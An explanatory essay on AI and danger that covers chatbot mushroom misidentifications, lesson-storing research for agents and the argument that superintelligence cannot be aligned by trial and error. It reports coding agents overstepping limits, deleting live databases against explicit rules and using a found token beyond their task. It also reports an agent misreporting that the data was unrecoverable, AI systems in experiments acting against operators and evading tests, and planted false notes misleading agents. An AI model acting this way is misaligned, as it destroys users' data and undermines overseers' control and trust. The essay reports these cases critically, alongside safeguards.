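The agents in the berry game and the mazes had to learn about danger from scratch. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, starts out with much of what people have written about danger. People now use these models as agents that can run commands, change files and use online services. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, and an agent may take them even when its instructions forbid it.

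### What a model gets from text

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word in enormous amounts of text and adjusting it after each error. To predict the end of "boil false morels twice and throw away the water", the model has to learn something from Finnish cooking advice. Because a wrong guess during training doesn't poison anyone, the model can learn the results of fatal experiments without anyone repeating them, much as a Tukanoan girl learns to process cassava without seeing anyone die. Unlike her, it learns from thousands of traditions at once, including some that contradict each other.

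Many failures are never written down. Foragers who die from what they ate can't report it, and people with a mild stomach upset rarely do. Others hide what they did, like the women in Bandundu when researchers asked them in private how long they soaked their cassava. A model trained on those interviews would have learned a safer practice than the one the women actually followed.

Skill is also hard to write down. An experienced mushroom picker goes by smell, texture, the season and what the mushroom is growing on, and may not be able to put all of this into words. Written advice may be true only where the writer lives. "The white ones are good to eat" could be sound advice in one country but lead someone to eat a death cap in another.

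### AI advice on wild mushrooms

SoraNews24's *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms, gets poisoned shortly after* (2025) describes a man in his seventies who picked wild mushrooms in the mountains of Nara, Japan, in November 2025. They looked like shiitake or oyster mushrooms. He tried to show them to experts at a botanical garden the next day, but the staff were unavailable, so he sent a photo to an AI. It replied that they were shiitake or oyster mushrooms and were edible. He grilled and ate them, and was vomiting within about half an hour. The mushrooms were tsukiyotake, a poisonous species. He was briefly hospitalized and recovered.

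The signs that identify the poisonous mushroom tsukiyotake are easy to miss in a photo. According to 和歌山市's official notice, *食中毒事件の発生について* (2025), it has a raised ring where the gills meet the stem, and often dark stains that are visible only when it is cut open. The notice also rejects two traditional sayings, that mushrooms which tear lengthwise are edible and that poisonous ones have bright colours. If a model was trained on Japanese text, its training data probably includes both the sayings and the corrections.

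长江日报's *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇，9岁男孩生死抢救8天* (2026) reports that in 2026 a family of three in China picked mushrooms that resembled jizong, an edible kind, and ate them after an AI tool identified them as non-toxic. All three fell ill. The nine-year-old son felt better after his mother made him vomit, but by early morning they were all vomiting. The boy's liver failed, and he went home after eight days of hospital treatment. The mushrooms contained the same type of poison as death caps.

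张 and 胡 (2026) explain in *真相来了丨极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* that AI tools for identifying mushrooms judge how a mushroom looks and cannot detect poison. The tool finds the labelled pictures most similar to the photo, then looks up whether that species is poisonous. A photo of the cap from above doesn't show the features that distinguish white jizong from the deadly mushroom that resembles it. White jizong has no ring on its stem, and a long root-like base connects it to an insect nest underground, while the deadly mushroom has a ring and a cup at its foot.

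South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* describes a test of 12 identification tools on more than 100 photos of nearly 60 species. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven, and the worst more than nine times in ten. At the best tool's error rate, a forager who checked ten different mushrooms would have about a one-in-five chance of getting all ten names right. The risk of poisoning is lower than the risk of a wrong name, since confusing two edible species does no harm. Each tool also calculated probabilities for a list of possible species but showed the user a single name, which hid how uncertain the identification was.

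A chatbot could do better by asking about smell and habitat, or by refusing to say that a mushroom is safe. In 杭州辟谣's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026), a Chinese fact-checking service gave several AI tools the same photo. Some said the mushroom was poisonous, others named only its genus or explained how to identify it, and all added a warning.

The same article describes a woman in Hong Kong who found an unfamiliar crab in a cooked seafood dish. An AI identified it as a highly poisonous species, and she threw the whole dish away. If the AI had been wrong, she would only have wasted a dinner, whereas the Chinese family's child nearly died. AI advice is therefore much safer as a reason to refuse a food than as a reason to eat it.

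Nobody knows how many poisonings AI advice has caused. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, reports that French poison specialists suspect AI is behind a recent jump in cases. A good year for mushrooms could also cause a jump, and hospital figures do not include people who avoided a poisonous meal thanks to AI.

Language models sometimes fail to give a warning that already exists in writing. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group Immediately Gives Tips* reports that a chatbot called FungiFriend suggested sautéing a mushroom in butter, although the mushroom was already known to accumulate arsenic.

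### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a programming agent made by Replit. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). He had also declared a freeze, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

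The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data by restoring an earlier version. He recovered it himself. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's introductory guide described a way to reverse changes, including changes to the database. If Lemkin had kept believing the agent, he might have lost data he could have saved.

On 24 April 2026, another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was a Cursor product running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While doing a routine job in a test version of the system, it found that some login details did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume.

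To do so, the agent needed access to Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume turned out to contain the live database, and the backups stored with it were lost too.

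Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Its instructions told it never to run destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Although the rule's wording did not cover deleting a storage volume, the reason for the rule clearly applied, just as someone who knows that one berry is deadly has reason to avoid another that looks like it.

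When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test version. This explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model produces explanations in the same way as any other text. The Replit agent's statement about recovering data, for example, was wrong.

At first, Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. Customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Three days after the deletion, he learned that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026), but this could not restore the lost working day.

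Crane also describes an incident from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Crane was angry with Cursor and had reason to choose cases that made it look bad, but he reports that a member of Cursor's team admitted there was a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent to planning.

### Missing knowledge and broken rules

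The man in Nara got bad advice at least partly because his photo left out what an expert would have checked, so better information could have prevented the mistake. Lemkin's agent already had the information it needed, since he had told it not to make changes. The PocketOS agent did not know that the volume held live data, but it also broke a rule, because it had no permission to delete a volume even in the test version.

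An agent that lacks knowledge can look it up or ask a mentor, as long as it recognises that it needs help. Repeating a rule the agent already has is less likely to help. The women in Bandundu knew that soaking cassava too briefly was dangerous, but did it anyway because they needed the money. Agents don't need money, but in both cases knowing the rule was not enough. Crane concludes that written instructions are only advice, and that the systems that carry out an agent's commands must enforce the limits.

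These incidents do not show how often agents break rules, because nobody reports the many tasks that go well. Even a very low rate could cause trouble, though. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one in 100,000 is destructive, the chance of at least one destructive action in a year is about 97%.

### How agents pass on lessons

A language model does not normally remember one task when it starts the next. The simplest remedy is a file of instructions that the agent reads before it begins. A user can add a rule after each accident, and every agent that reads the file gets the rule without having the accident itself. Railway publishes such files, which list what agents should check before they change a live system.

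An agent can also collect lessons for itself. In *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents write lessons from their successes and failures in simulated households, an online shop and science experiments. A program looked up the lessons that seemed relevant to each new task. It ran tasks with and without the lessons to find out which ones helped, counting wasted steps as well as failures. It then updated its estimate of each lesson's value using the same kind of rule that Lindström's foragers used for food. With one language model, the average success rate rose from 58.2% without lessons to 85.3% with them.

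Lessons do not always help. With the same model, two older methods of reusing experience had success rates of 39.7% and 36.3% in the online shop, compared with 42.3% without any lessons. Testing each lesson can weed out bad ones, but it means doing the task without the lesson, as Henrich's imaginary mother did when she left out steps in preparing cassava. This is harmless in a simulated shop, but nobody should test a rule against deleting live databases by occasionally letting an agent break it.

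Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, stored lessons in small additions to the model instead of in text. When their agent failed a task, it reviewed what it had done and wrote up to 24 short examples of what to do instead. The program used these examples to train an "adapter", a small set of extra numbers that changes how the model behaves, and left the model's original numbers unchanged. It stored each adapter with a description of its task so that it could find the right one for a similar task.

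To test whether such repairs last, Kansal and colleagues used 185 online research, simulated office software and typed computer command tasks that the agent had previously failed. The agent met each task three times, with up to two attempts each time. The unmodified agent got the same number of attempts. The table shows how many tasks each agent solved, calculated from the published percentages, and the share of its first successes it kept.

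| | Unmodified agent | Agent with stored lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first encounter | 42 | 52 |
| Also solved at the second | 22 (52.4%) | 40 (76.9%) |
| Solved at all three | 18 (42.9%) | 35 (67.3%) |

The lessons made the agent succeed more reliably, but it still failed at least once on 150 of the 185 tasks. Most of the benefit came from the research tasks, where the agent solved 20 of 101 every time with the lessons and seven without them. On tasks that involved typing commands, where an agent might delete a database, it solved seven of 44 every time with the lessons and six without them.

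Some lessons also worked on new tasks. The agent's success rate on 86 harder research questions rose from 41% to 51% when it used adapters from 28 easy ones it had failed. A second attempt without the adapters would have raised it to 43%.

This method is poorly suited to irreversible errors because somebody or something has to notice a failure before the agent can learn from it. The program also normally starts each task with the unmodified model and loads an adapter only after that attempt has failed. If the first attempt permanently deletes a database, the program will load the right adapter too late to prevent the loss.

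### How wrong lessons can spread

Kansal and colleagues found that an adapter meant for a different kind of task made the agent do worse than with no adapter. Such a mistake can't spread to other types of model, because the adapter doesn't work in them. A mistake in a written lesson can spread much further, since any model can read it, but people can also read and correct it.

Wrong lessons can get into the text that later models learn from. In 2023, mushroom guides apparently written by AI went on sale on Amazon. Fortune's *AI written mushroom hunting guides sold on Amazon potentially deadly* (2023) reports that some gave "smell and taste" as a way to identify mushrooms. Leon Frey, a foraging guide, feared this would encourage people to taste them. If developers train new models on such books, the models may repeat the advice. A reader who checks a book against a chatbot could then find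 that they agree because both contain the same mistake.

Someone could also plant a false lesson. An agent that reads shared notes may be unable to tell who wrote them or whether the events in them happened. For example, someone could write that a command deletes only test data and mislead every agent that reads the note. Zhang and colleagues' tests would probably catch a lesson that often causes failures, but they could easily miss one that does harm once in a thousand uses. Similarly, a village can eat a food for a century without noticing that it kills one in a thousand of the people who eat it.

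### Making mistakes survivable

A rat survives many poisons because it eats only a little at first. Companies can similarly limit the damage from an agent's mistakes by letting it work on a test copy. After the Replit incident, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would automatically keep test and live databases separate, improve its tools for undoing changes, and add a mode in which the agent could only plan.

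A test copy protects the live system only if the agent cannot get out of it. The PocketOS agent was working in a test copy, but the token it found also gave it access to the live data. A token that worked only for web addresses would have stopped it. Crane complains that Railway did not offer such limits. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that the company did offer tokens with narrower access, but admits that the choice was not obvious to users.

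A backup protects against a mistake only if the same mistake cannot destroy it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of deleting the live data, and a separate backup has a 1% chance of failing. If these events are independent, the chance of losing both copies is one in 10,000. If the backup is in the same volume as the data, the chance is at least 1%, because the command that deletes the data also deletes the backup.

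Railway also extended its 48-hour delay on deleting volumes to commands sent by programs. Previously, only people who deleted a volume through its website had that time to change their minds, while a program's command took effect at once. The delay would have saved PocketOS, whose founder noticed the loss within minutes, but it would not help a company that took a month to discover that an agent had deleted rarely used records.

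Another safeguard is to require a person's approval before the agent does anything destructive. Crane wants this to include a step that the agent cannot complete itself, such as answering a text message. But the person has to understand what they are approving. Someone who sees a hundred harmless requests a day may approve the dangerous one out of habit, and someone asked to approve deleting a volume whose name is a meaningless code can't tell much from the request about what the volume contains.

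A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot make people forget a secret that an agent has published, and it may be unable to recover money the agent has sent or stop a program that has copied itself to other computers. When an agent could cause such harm, it is safer to isolate it from the outside world.

### When nobody is left to learn

All these safeguards assume that people will still be there to restore the data or change the rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, think this assumption fails for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They therefore argue that AI alignment, the work of making AI systems want what their makers intend, cannot mature through trial and error. They make this argument in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an online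 supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Early submarines often crashed, flooded or exploded, and engineers learned from these disasters how to build better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might learn to align a superintelligence in the same way if they could restart the world a few dozen times after destroying it. But in reality, nobody would be left to learn from the first fatal failure and try again.

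They do not think that warning signs solve the problem, and they cite the *Titan* as an example. This small submarine, made by OceanGate, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its carbon-fibre hull had sensors meant to reveal any weakness. In 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations warned that the hull could fail within milliseconds and that monitoring was not enough. The company fired him. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and several more dives went well. In June 2023, the hull collapsed and killed everyone aboard.

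OceanGate had the measurements but no good theory for interpreting them, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in the same position. In controlled experiments, researchers have sometimes got AI systems to try to kill their operators, but they cannot tell how far the systems are playing a role familiar from stories. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that systems able to recognise a test may stop showing this behaviour when people are watching.

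Outside experts also warned OceanGate about the *Titan*, and the company carried on, so the case is not purely an example of missing knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that these experts could guess what might go wrong. They think AI is in a worse position, because nobody understands AI systems as well as engineers understand hulls.

The opposing view is that developers can learn from the failures of systems too weak to kill everyone, then correct the training or the written rules before building the next one. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked on one will probably work on its successor. Biologists did something similar when they gave goannas small toads before the large ones arrived.

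A predator can learn to avoid large toads by eating a small one because the two look and taste alike. Goannas trained with toad sausages refused live toads in tests but survived no longer in the wild than untrained ones. Pessimists about AI expect the last step, to a system that can keep learning and inventing by itself, to be more like the change from a sausage to a toad. Such a system may find options that no earlier system had. If so, good behaviour in weaker systems would be poor evidence of what it will do.

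Much depends on how many dangerous faults first appear in a form that people survive. Suppose ten dangerous faults each have an independent 80% chance of appearing early enough in a weaker system. The chance that all ten do is only about 11%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 90%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a single correction might fix several faults, but the example shows why learning from most faults may not be enough.

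Developers also have to act on what they learn, and the lessons have to reach other companies. Replit announced its separation of test and live databases in July 2025. Nine months later, another company's agent, working in a test version of PocketOS's system, deleted a live database on Railway's servers. Railway did not add its 48-hour delay for commands until after the deletion.
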